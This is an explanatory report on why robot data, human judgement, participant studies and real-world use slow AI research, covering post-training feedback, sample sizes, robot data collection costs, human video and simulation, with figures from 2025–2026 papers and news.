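# Physical-world data and human participants as bottlenecks in AI research

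## Which parts of AI research cannot run at software speed?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) research happens on computers. Researchers write programs, run them on large clusters of chips, measure how the resulting systems behave, and change the programs. A smaller part of the work depends on robots moving through real rooms, people judging whether answers are good, volunteers taking part in studies, and customers using a finished product, and faster software does little to speed these up.

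The difference matters more as AI systems take over the computer work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Training more human researchers takes years, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a developer with enough chips could start about twenty times more copies of an artificial researcher within hours or weeks. The paper adds that this argument covers only the thinking, and that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

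### How a model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents these stages for a family of six openly released models in unusual detail.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. People wrote much of this text years earlier, and programs wrote a good deal of the rest. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. Nobody has to wait for a person during pretraining, so computation takes up the time. For the 32-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 chips.

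Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples written by people or a stronger model. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, is scored on them and is adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The K2 Team used this method to train five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged them in a few minutes. Each specialist trained in a software environment, such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a simulated user (another model playing the customer), and an automatic verifier scored the outcome. Someone has to design each environment, but the training inside it runs without people.

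Many qualities, such as whether a summary is clear or advice is tactful, cannot be checked automatically. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes two dominant forms of feedback for them. The first is human preference data, which record which of two outputs a person judged better. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained against the reward model at machine speed, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second is rubrics, detailed lists of criteria that experts write for grading each answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, puts RLHF last of its eight stages, after reasoning, coding and tool use. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from reinforcement learning on modest amounts of expert-written rubrics. With either method, people can provide their judgments or rubrics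 before the training run, which then reuses them many times.

Published training times are a poor guide to how long human input delays post-training. Post-training took 13.3 days for the largest K2 model and about nine for Olmo 3, but the K2 figure excludes the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran trials and queued for machines. Any wait for human data would fall in those gaps.

Much of AI evaluation consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a program scores. Evaluations need human participants when the question is about people, such as whether a novice does better at a task with the model than without it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with experts in AI safety and ethics, found that the most direct constraints on such research were a lack of time, funding and good participants. One interviewee had to give up a study of how people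 interact with AI after losing a major grant.

Some data comes from users, so Anthropic cannot collect it until people are using a product. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists conversations that users submit as feedback, conversations flagged for breaking the company's usage policy, and conversations from users who have agreed to their use in training. For a recent model, Anthropic also mentions bug reports.

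### A test for slow steps

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers how they spent their days, and all of them described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Enough automated programmers would remove most of those hours, so the time a task takes today is a poor guide to whether it would hold up a heavily automated laboratory. A better test is to imagine a laboratory with unlimited software labour and today's computing power, and ask which waits would remain. The parts of research that would still have to wait for the physical world or for people cannot run at software speed.

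Scarce computing power is a different limit. A pretraining run would still take weeks, but more chips would shorten it, and nobody outside the data centre would have to do anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly models compute, human labour and data as separate bottlenecks. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in eleven interviews and data in five.

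Four kinds of slow step pass the test, which concerns only how long a step takes. Software labour might still find a way to avoid these steps, perhaps by simulating them or by inventing models that learn from far less data (forecasters disagree about how soon). The table compares the four kinds with a laboratory experiment in biology.

| Slow step | What one result waits for | How to get more results per week |
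|---|---|---|
| Robot interaction | A machine finishing its movement | More robots and operators |
| Human judgement | A person reading, thinking and deciding | More qualified judges |
| Study with participants | Recruitment, consent and the period under study | More participants at once |
| Signals from real use | A release, then users going about their business | More users, or several versions side by side |
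| Laboratory experiment | A cell, animal or patient changing | More samples at once |

Nature sets the length of the laboratory experiment, which makes it the cleanest case. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, express the total time of a project as

total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + non-compressible time.

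Their worked example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which are biology that nobody can hurry. Suppose AI speeds up the mental work a hundredfold and the compressible laboratory work twenty-five-fold. The project then takes 3.6 months, and the biology accounts for 3 of them. (Most of the senior biomedical researchers they consulted thought those speed-ups too high for designing and running experiments.)

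Most slow steps in AI research are less fixed than those in the laboratory. A person can compare two short answers in about a minute, and no physical limit determines how long a company takes to find that person. The closest match to the laboratory is a study whose question specifies a period of time, such as whether students remember more after a term with an AI tutor. Other waits that seem fixed are set by institutions. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of between 50 and 138 days, but a committee could in principle meet sooner.

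### Latency, throughput, cost and access

People who call data "slow" may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

Latency is how long one result takes to arrive. One researcher whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted described a project that measured an effect three months after an intervention. Ten times the budget would have paid for ten times the participants, but the result would still have taken three months.

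Throughput is the number of results that arrive per week when many are under way in parallel, and spending money is an effective way to raise it. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson imagines 1,000 people in a given job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras. In four months they would produce over 300 years of recorded experience, though each recorded hour would still take an hour. Laboratory automation often works in the same way. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in eight days, about forty times the manual rate, and they warn against mistaking this kind of gain for faster individual experiments.

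High throughput is enough when a laboratory can decide in advance everything it wants to find out, but it helps much less when each result determines what to try next. For example, ten successive week-long rounds of feedback take ten weeks, whether ten people or ten thousand answer in each round.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human preference judgement at about $1.30 in annotators' pay, against one to two cents for a synthetic one. Ten thousand human judgements at this rate come to $13,000, while the computing for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. So for ordinary crowd work, as opposed to specialist work, price alone is a weak explanation of delay at a well-funded developer. The paper lists the longer development cycle as a separate drawback of human annotation.

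Access is whether a developer can get the data or the people at all. Many firms believe their internal records set them apart from competitors, and Forethought notes that AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson expects generous payment or exclusive arrangements to overcome most refusals, but he gives several reasons why this could fail, including distrust of the AI company and resistance from employees who fear replacement. Skilled people can also be hard to hire. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, attacks that hide hostile instructions in material the model reads. Designing the tasks takes expert red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could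 slow the superintelligence race*, McIntyre says that the world has only so many top red-teamers to hire, and that rushing the work produces "slop". A developer with a bigger budget may hire those experts away from a rival, but spending more does not quickly train new ones.

### The stock and the flow of human data

The human material used to train a model comes partly from a stock of what people have already written or recorded, and partly from a flow of what they must newly produce for AI developers. Company disclosures show both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public sources, partnerships, synthetic generation and human writers. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on openness, quotes a comparable list for the Claude 4 models. That list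 includes web pages up to March 2025, which belong to the stock, and work from data-labelling services and paid contractors, which was part of the flow when it was produced.

A developer with permission can copy existing data as fast as its network allows, but the supply is finite. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. New data arrives only as fast as people produce it. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on external data at billions of dollars a year, still far below what they spend on computing.

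Data that takes time to collect can be reused without that delay once it has been recorded. When Banerjee and colleagues trained models in 2026, they could use human comparisons that other teams had published in 2020 and 2022 instead of waiting for annotators. However, older data cannot include people's opinions of models built after it was collected.

Data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage, a distinction Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity calls for more of the same kind of data, such as more encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality calls for better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem. A shortage of coverage means that the data lack some skill altogether. One of Davidson's examples is building a financial model in Excel when the existing files show only finished spreadsheets. More finished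 spreadsheets would not fill this gap, because they don't show the order in which the analyst worked. Somebody has to be recorded building one, so a developer with trillions of tokens can still have to wait for a few hundred hours of recordings.

### How many results are enough

The time a slow step takes also depends on how many results the researchers need, and two standard formulas give a rough answer. The first applies when they want to know whether one version of something succeeds more often than another. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two true success rates. The number of trials required in each group is about

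n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.84 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Suppose half the students pass a test after using one AI tutor and 60% pass after using another. The bracket comes to 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, the squared difference is 0.01, and n is about 385 students per group. If only 55% pass with the second tutor, n rises to about 1,560 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of students needed. If the test takes place three months after the lessons, the laboratory has to wait three months even if it enrols all the students at once.

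The other formula, the "rule of three", is for rare events that have not yet happened. If n trials produce no events, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At a true rate p, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A model that gives no dangerous answer in 300 test conversations may still give one in up to 1% of conversations. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. If each one needs a human tester for ten minutes, that is 5,000 hours of work. Both formulas assume independent trials under realistic conditions, so 300 conversations with the same tester count for fewer than 300.

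## Why does robot data have to be collected in real time?

Robots learn mostly from recordings of movement, and a recording takes at least as long to make as the movement it shows. Language-model developers could draw on an estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable text that people had already written. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) finds no comparable public stock of robot data, so most of it has to be newly recorded.

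### What a robot learns from

A demonstration is a recording of one attempt at a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes what a demonstration usually contains. Each time step t has a camera image oₜ, the robot's state qₜ (chiefly its joint positions) and the action aₜ, which is the command that moved the robot. A written instruction c, such as "put the cup on the shelf", applies to the whole recording.

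Imitation learning uses these recordings to train a policy, the model that controls the robot. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the policy receives the image, state and instruction from one moment and predicts the action that followed. The training program compares this prediction with the recorded action and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. Each moment can serve as a training example, so a ten-second clip supplies many.

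A narrow task needs little data. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an existing general policy further on 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks, including stacking cups and folding a towel. Each demonstration lasted between 11 and 28 seconds. The resulting policies succeeded in 84 of 100 trials, but when the team put an unfamiliar cloth on the table and changed the colour of the light, successes fell to 46. The demonstrations had covered the movements but not the variety of places where a robot might make them, and that variety accounts for much of the demand for data.

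### Four ways to record it

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through the task with a controller, a glove or a second pair of arms, while a computer records data from the cameras and joints. The robot performs every action as it is recorded, so the data contains only actions it can perform. However, Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they demonstrate delicate work poorly. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says that eight hours of this work yields only eight hours of data. In practice the yield is lower, because operators also spend time on resets and pauses. Zhang and colleagues logged 36 to 65 seconds of operator time for each demonstration of 11 to 28 seconds.

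They estimate that labour costs about $290 per usable hour in North America (range $190 to $520), based on an AI model's analysis of a web survey and the team's own log. A Chinese supplier quoted them $117 for the complete service. A laboratory that collects its own data also has to pay for the robot, and *HumanScale* (2026) gives about $20,000 per station for ALOHA, a low-cost design. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up useful for training.

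With a hand-held gripper, a person can record data without a robot by doing the task directly with a device that has jaws like the robot's. The original version, as described in *UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection* (2026), records video from the wrist and how far the jaws are open, and software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video and motion sensors. That path is used in place of a recorded robot action. The paper that introduced the device, *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), reports that people arranged cups more than three times as fast with it as by teleoperation with a space mouse, a small desktop controller, but at 48% of the speed of a bare hand. *DexPort* (2026), which adapts the idea to robot hands with fingers, reports that its device collected only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many demonstrations as experts using better teleoperation controls.

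*TacUMI* (2026) points out that standard hand-held devices rely on vision, so they don't record touch or the forces between gripper and object. A person can also move the device into positions the robot's arm cannot reach. Collectors usually filter out recordings with such positions afterwards, but *RUMI* (2026) projects an image of the robot into the operator's headset so that the operator notices them while recording.

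Data is cheaper when it is recorded without a robot. Yi (易, 2026), writing for the business site Huxiu, surveyed the Chinese market in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sells herself to robots"). Portable data recorded without a robot sold for 100 to 300 yuan an hour ($15 to $44), and teleoperated data sold for 500 to 1,000 yuan ($73 to $146).

Egocentric video needs only a camera on the head. People work with their own hands at close to normal speed, and the camera can go wherever they go. But the recording contains no robot, and Lee and colleagues describe two resulting gaps, both of which software can partly close. The first is that the video shows a human arm where the robot's camera will see a mechanical one. The second is that software has to estimate the hand's pose and convert it to joint commands, although human and robot hands differ in shape. The video also doesn't record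 grip force. Much of the footage is unusable. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang reports that the founder of Objectways, a data company, told CNN that only about half of what contractors submitted could be used. When Yi recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes.

Robots can also record their own real actions as they attempt a task, without a person steering them. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the example of Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, whose machines sort parcels in warehouses. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. In four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data. Customers pay for the sorting, so the data is a by-product with no separate hourly price.

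This method works only for tasks that a robot can already do fairly well. Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, says in Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) that robots should reach about 70 out of 100 before they go into real workplaces. Customers have to be patient with less capable robots. In a Beijing flat that Rest of World visited, a humanoid from X Square Robot spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing while a human housekeeper did most of the chores. The resident paid 149 yuan ($22) for three hours. The data can also lack variety. Thousands of factory robots run around the clock, but most repeat the same few movements, and Goldberg says companies save little of the data.

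### The collection industry in 2026

China had more than 70 robot training grounds in operation at the end of June 2026, with 46 more planned or under construction, according to an incomplete count by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Zhang (2026) reports the figures, via the Xinhua news agency, in the Global Times article *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*. Six months earlier, the research firm Interact Analysis had counted just over 50, including planned ones, according to Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?*. At these training grounds, people steer robots through full-size copies of homes, shops and production lines.

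Figures for how much data each robot produces vary widely. Xiong reports in *Data Hunger* that one Beijing centre collects 15,000 hours a month from over 120 machines, or about four hours per machine per day. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 analysis in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, gives a much lower figure for a large site run by the robot maker AgiBot. A reporter there watched one station produce about 200 clips in a day. At 10.7 seconds per clip, the average in AgiBot's published dataset, that is roughly 36 minutes of recording. The site assigns at least one operator to every robot.

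By the newsletter's calculation, wages and robot depreciation cost 740 to 890 yuan per usable hour at 36 minutes a day, near the top of the selling price range. At the site's average output since it opened, the cost exceeds 3,900 yuan per usable hour. That average includes the start-up months, and the calculation uses another manufacturer's robot price, so it probably overstates the cost at a mature site. But the robot loses value every day, even when nobody is recording with it, so idle time raises the cost of each usable hour.

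American sites charge more. At Encord's facility in Hayward, California, an operator makes robot arms pour the same cup of coffee hundreds of times a day and deletes the attempts that spill. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* reported in June 2026 that Encord charges up to $1,000 per hour of data. Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robots in Massachusetts with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines. Remote control lets a company hire where wages are lower, but each operator still works in real time.

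Home recording has grown faster because it needs no robots. Micro1, a California company, told CNN that about 4,000 people in 71 countries were sending it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. In April 2026 the Chinese retailer JD.com announced a plan to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each if all of them took part.

The pay is low. CNN reports hourly wages of $5 to $20 depending on the region, but a woman in Shandong told Rest of World that she earned 20 yuan ($3) an hour for filming her housework six hours a day. A seamstress whom Yi interviewed received 10 yuan an hour on top of her normal wage for wearing a camera at her machine. Maniformer, an AgiBot subsidiary known in Chinese as Mifeng, advertised 45 yuan an hour, but Yi found that the base rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour and that only the highest daily bonus raised it to 45.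 Renting the camera cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise, so a worker who earned the base rate and paid full rent spent nearly all the pay from the first two accepted hours of each day on the camera.

Footage then needs cleaning, labelling and often a reconstruction of the hand's movements. A widely repeated estimate puts this work at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for the filming. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) traces the estimate to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which got it from a single unnamed industry expert. If Yi is right that such data sells for 100 to 300 yuan, the estimate can't apply to ordinary sales, though it may apply to footage made to one buyer's detailed specification. *HumanScale* treats the processing as work that developers can automate for a one-time computing cost.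 If that is correct, better software would cut what may be the larger part of the bill, but filming would take just as long.

### The 100,000-year gap

In an August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model, citing a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected in under a year. At that rate, matching the language data would take 100,000 years.

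Goldberg doesn't define a year, but two calculations suggest that he means 8,760 hours, day and night. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading the largest K2 model's 15.1 trillion tokens would take about 790 million hours. That is 90,000 years of reading day and night, or 270,000 years at eight hours a day, and the first figure is much closer to his. The Ambi figures also fit this definition. Spreading 22 round-the-clock years over 100 million parcels gives about seven seconds per parcel. Working years of 2,000 hours would give only 1.6 seconds, which is implausibly quick for a machine handling boxes.

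So the gap is about 876 million hours. The table shows how long fleets of two sizes would take to fill it, depending on how much usable data each robot records.

| Hours recorded per robot per day | 10,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (a hypothetical two-shift day) | 15 years | 18 months |
| 4 (the Beijing centre, from Xiong's figures) | 60 years | 6 years |
| 0.6 (AgiBot's station) | 400 years | 40 years |

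The 100,000-year figure is therefore based on the pace of one collection effort in 2025, and more robots would shorten it almost in proportion. The top row is optimistic because no site described here comes close to 16 recorded hours a day. Keeping 100,000 robots busy for two shifts a day would also take at least 200,000 operators, which is fewer than JD.com hopes to recruit.

Money is a more serious obstacle. At the Chinese quote of $117 an hour, 876 million hours would cost about $100 billion. The research firm CB Insights, cited in the Miami Herald article, puts investment in robotics in 2026 at $10 billion.

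Nobody knows whether robots need that much. Goldberg equates an hour of reading with an hour of robot data, although the reader takes in about 14,000 words and the robot records several streams of video and joint positions. He expects robots to need more data than language models did. The brokerage GF Securities, which Zhang cites via the *People's Daily*, estimates that practical use requires at least 10 million hours, about 1% of Goldberg's total. At the Chinese quote, this would cost roughly $1.2 billion, and 10,000 robots recording four hours a day would finish in about eight months. Two people who sell data have given higher figures. Maniformer's founder has suggested 100 million hours, and a Micro1 executive told CNN that the answer is probably billions. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea of reaching general-purpose robots through teleoperation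 and egocentric video is "very unproven".

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would combine learned policies with conventional methods such as motion planning, which calculates a path for the arm from geometry, to build a robot that does one job well enough to sell. The robot would collect data while it worked, and its makers would use the data to improve it and extend it to related tasks, as Ambi went from sorting parcels to stacking them. This removes the need for most of the operators and gives customers a reason to pay for the machines. Goldberg has a commercial interest in the approach, though the parcel data shows that it can work for at least one kind of job.

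Data for a single new task can already be gathered quickly. At Zhang and colleagues' pace, an operator records a hundred demonstrations in one to two hours, and the Beijing centre told Yicai Global that it processes a day's recordings overnight and can deliver them the next day. The long waits come from repeated rounds of collection. Xi says that it first took several months of work to improve Robotera's logistics robots, and he thinks better data could cut this to a few weeks for later robots in similar places. Someone also has to choose the right things to record, and Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the data company Labellerr AI, told CNN that even robotics laboratories are unsure what data they will need in twelve months.

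## Can human video and simulation replace hours on real robots?

Developers can now do most of a robot model's training on video of people, and they can train a robot to walk almost entirely in simulation. For handling objects, though, every model described here still needed some data from real robots, and its makers had to test it on real robots.

### How a model learns from video without robot actions

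A policy has to output motor commands, and a video of someone washing a cup contains none. Developers start by training a model to predict a video's next frames from the earlier ones, and the training program compares the predictions with the real footage. To predict well, the model has to learn regularities, such as that a cup falls when a hand lets go of it.

A model trained only on prediction doesn't learn which movement caused which change, so developers add a substitute for the missing actions. One method is to estimate the person's hand pose and convert it to robot joint angles. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this using 21 points on the hand in each frame. The estimates are noisy, and hand-pose software works poorly when something hides the hand.

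The other method has a model work out its own labels, called latent actions. In the version that Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, describe, an encoder looks at two consecutive frames, fₜ and fₜ₊₁, and compresses what happened between them into 32 numbers, âₜ. A decoder receives only fₜ and those 32 numbers, and has to reconstruct fₜ₊₁. Training maximises the average of

log p(fₜ₊₁ | âₜ, fₜ) − β × KL(q(âₜ | fₜ, fₜ₊₁) ‖ p(âₜ)).

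The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second discourages the encoder from encoding more information than it needs. KL measures how far the encoder's output, q, departs from a fixed default distribution, p, and β sets the size of the penalty. Because the decoder already has the earlier frame, the best use of the encoder's 32 numbers is to describe what changed. In first-person video, that is mostly the person's own movement, and similar movements get similar numbers whether a person or a robot makes them.

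Latent actions are nearly as useful as recorded ones. Gao and colleagues trained some models on video with latent actions and others on video with hand movements recorded by gloves or a headset, then gave all of them the same robot data. On two test sets, training with latent actions improved picture accuracy by 75% and 88% as much as training with recorded movements. Training on video without any action labels gave 58% of the improvement from recorded movements on one set and none on the other. All these improvements were small, about half a decibel or less.

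The last step needs a robot. The developer replaces the part of the model that handles latent or human actions with one for the robot's real commands, then trains the model further on robot recordings. This stage can be short. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that a model trained on one robot adapted to a different one with 30 minutes of "play" data. It also reports that 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot, with no actions attached, improved performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. The system is a world-action model, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as a model that builds on a pretrained video model and predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do.

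### What more data buys

Dyna Robotics (2026) ran the largest test of human video so far with its world-action model DYNA-2, announced in August. The company trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of first-person video, with no robot footage at this stage. According to a summary of the technical report in gmagazine, each larger collection contained the smaller ones and kept the same mix of sources. Dyna then trained every version further on robot data for 14 tasks, with at most 10 hours per task.

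| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Gain over previous row | Extra hours per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | | |
| 10,000 | 28% | 8 points | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 45% | 17 points | 5,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 8 points | 113,000 |

Each tenfold increase helped, but the last points took about a hundred times as many hours as the first. Those last points may still be worth the money. At the Chinese prices of $15 to $44 an hour for data recorded without a robot, the final 900,000 hours would cost between $14 million and $40 million. The same number of teleoperated hours would cost about $105 million at the quoted $117 an hour.

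Most of the last gain came from a single task. No version trained on 100,000 hours or less could turn the key in a lockbox, but the million-hour version scored 90% on it. If the average weights all tasks equally, the key accounts for more than six of the final eight points, and the other 13 tasks together rose only from about 48% to 50%. Developers can't easily plan around such gains, because nothing in the first three results showed that the model was about to learn this task.

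Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that software labelled the footage with estimated hand poses, wrist movements and grasps, so the announcement is only partly right to describe this as training on video "instead of scarce action data". In a separate experiment, Dyna added 50,000 hours of unlabelled video to 50,000 labelled hours, which cut the model's error in predicting the actions in unfamiliar robot recordings from 0.340 to 0.120. Adding 750,000 unlabelled hours to 250,000 labelled ones cut the error only from 0.10 to 0.084. Unlabelled video therefore helps most when labelled video is scarce. Dyna designed and scored all these tests and has not released the model.

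EgoScale covers a shorter range but gives more detail. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video, then trained each on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. They used 100 demonstrations per task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. Average task completion, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting hand movements in new human videos followed a simple line,

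L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D,

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Even on that reading the line reaches zero at about three million hours. The trend therefore has to flatten before then, although the researchers saw no sign of it in the range they tested.

Recordings from hand-held grippers show a similar pattern. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of these recordings. The computing budget limited the scaling test to about 20,000 hours. After further training on robot data, a version trained without gripper recordings succeeded in 26% of attempts at four household tasks in unfamiliar homes and settings. The success rate rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours of recordings and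 to 75% with the full 20,000. The last doubling added 6 points. Xiaomi has not published a comparison showing what the other 80,000 hours added.

Adding robot data also still improves performance. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the robot maker AgiBot's research team, scaled labelled robot demonstrations from 300 to 30,000 hours, though it is sometimes grouped with the human-video studies. All versions started from components that AgiBot had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of video and robot movement. The team then tested them on 100 short tasks, with new objects and rooms and no practice on the tasks. Success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. On a second robot, which supplied less than 2% of the data, success rose from 13.4% to 31.1%, which means much of the data from one robot was useful to the other.

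Success varied widely between skills and tended to be higher for those with more hours of data. The robots had 824 hours of data on wiping and succeeded at it 77% of the time. They had only 65 hours on sweeping, a similar movement, and succeeded 3% of the time. They had 16 hours on zips and failed all 240 attempts across both robots and all four data sizes. In the trend fitted across 19 kinds of skill, ten times as many hours of a skill is associated with about seven times the odds of success, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 44%. This is a correlation, and some skills are harder than others, but it suggests that a developer who wants a robot to do up zips should collect data on that skill rather than another 10,000 hours of general housework.

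### Simulators built from equations and from video

A physics simulator uses the equations of mechanics to calculate how a robot and its surroundings would move. It can run thousands of copies of the robot at once and score every attempt automatically, so the robot can learn by trial and error without anyone picking it up when it falls. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty, using a single graphics chip. The resulting policy worked on the real robot.

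Walking suits simulation because there is little to model incorrectly. Engineers can measure the robot's weight and motors, and its feet usually touch only the ground. The policy can work from joint and balance sensors, so the simulation does not have to look realistic. To handle the remaining errors, developers use domain randomisation, varying the friction, weights and motor delays between simulated attempts so that the policy learns a gait that works across the whole range. The real values then only need to lie within that range.

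Handling objects is harder to simulate. A hand touches thousands of different things whose friction, weight and stiffness nobody has measured, and a small error in friction can determine whether a cup slips. Cloth and other soft materials can bend in far more ways than a rigid leg. Topic Queue describes GAUGE, a benchmark that compared three widely used physics engines with measurements of real objects in 14 families of task. No engine was accurate in all 14, and the largest errors came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape.

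When Zheng and colleagues tested their model on a humanoid, it controlled the arms and hands using what it had learned from human video, while a separately trained policy handled balance and walking.

A learned simulator, or world model, replaces the equations with a video model. It takes the current image and the robot's next actions and generates the images that should follow. Gao and colleagues built DreamDojo by training an existing video model on 44,711 hours of first-person video with latent actions, then on a smaller amount of data from each target robot. The model learns how objects such as towels behave from footage, so nobody has to measure a towel's stiffness. An operator can steer a virtual robot inside DreamDojo in real time with the same controller used for a real one.

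But generated video can look right while the physics is wrong. GAUGE also tested six video generators, which produced paths of the right general shape but with the wrong accelerations and momentum transfer. DreamDojo does badly with actions that are rare in its training data, such as slapping and fast waving.

DreamDojo can still improve a robot's choices. In a fruit-packing test, Gao and colleagues had five versions of a policy each propose a movement. DreamDojo predicted the result of each, and another model picked the most promising one for the robot to carry out. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing a proposal at random.

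### Levine's case for real data

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. Levine calls all three surrogate data, and the title compares them to a spork, a cross between a spoon and a fork that does neither job well.

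Levine argues that a surrogate can teach a robot a behaviour only if the robot can perform it, the surrogate can demonstrate it, and the two look similar enough for the lesson to carry over. He expects the last condition to become harder to meet as models improve, because more powerful models are better at distinguishing human examples from robot ones and can learn to treat them differently. Developers can disguise the difference, for example by painting a robot arm over the human one, but then the model loses information it could have used. Levine would instead train on broad experience from real robots and add surrogate data as a further source of knowledge about the world. His company collects real robot data on a large scale, so he has a stake in the answer.

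The 2026 models bear out his claim that robots remain necessary, though the amounts vary enormously.

| Model | Main training data recorded without a robot | Robot data added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours of first-person video | 4 hours across 344 tasks, then up to 100 demonstrations per test task |
| DYNA-2 | 1 million hours of first-person video | Up to 10 hours for each of 14 tasks |
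| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers | Over 7,200 hours |

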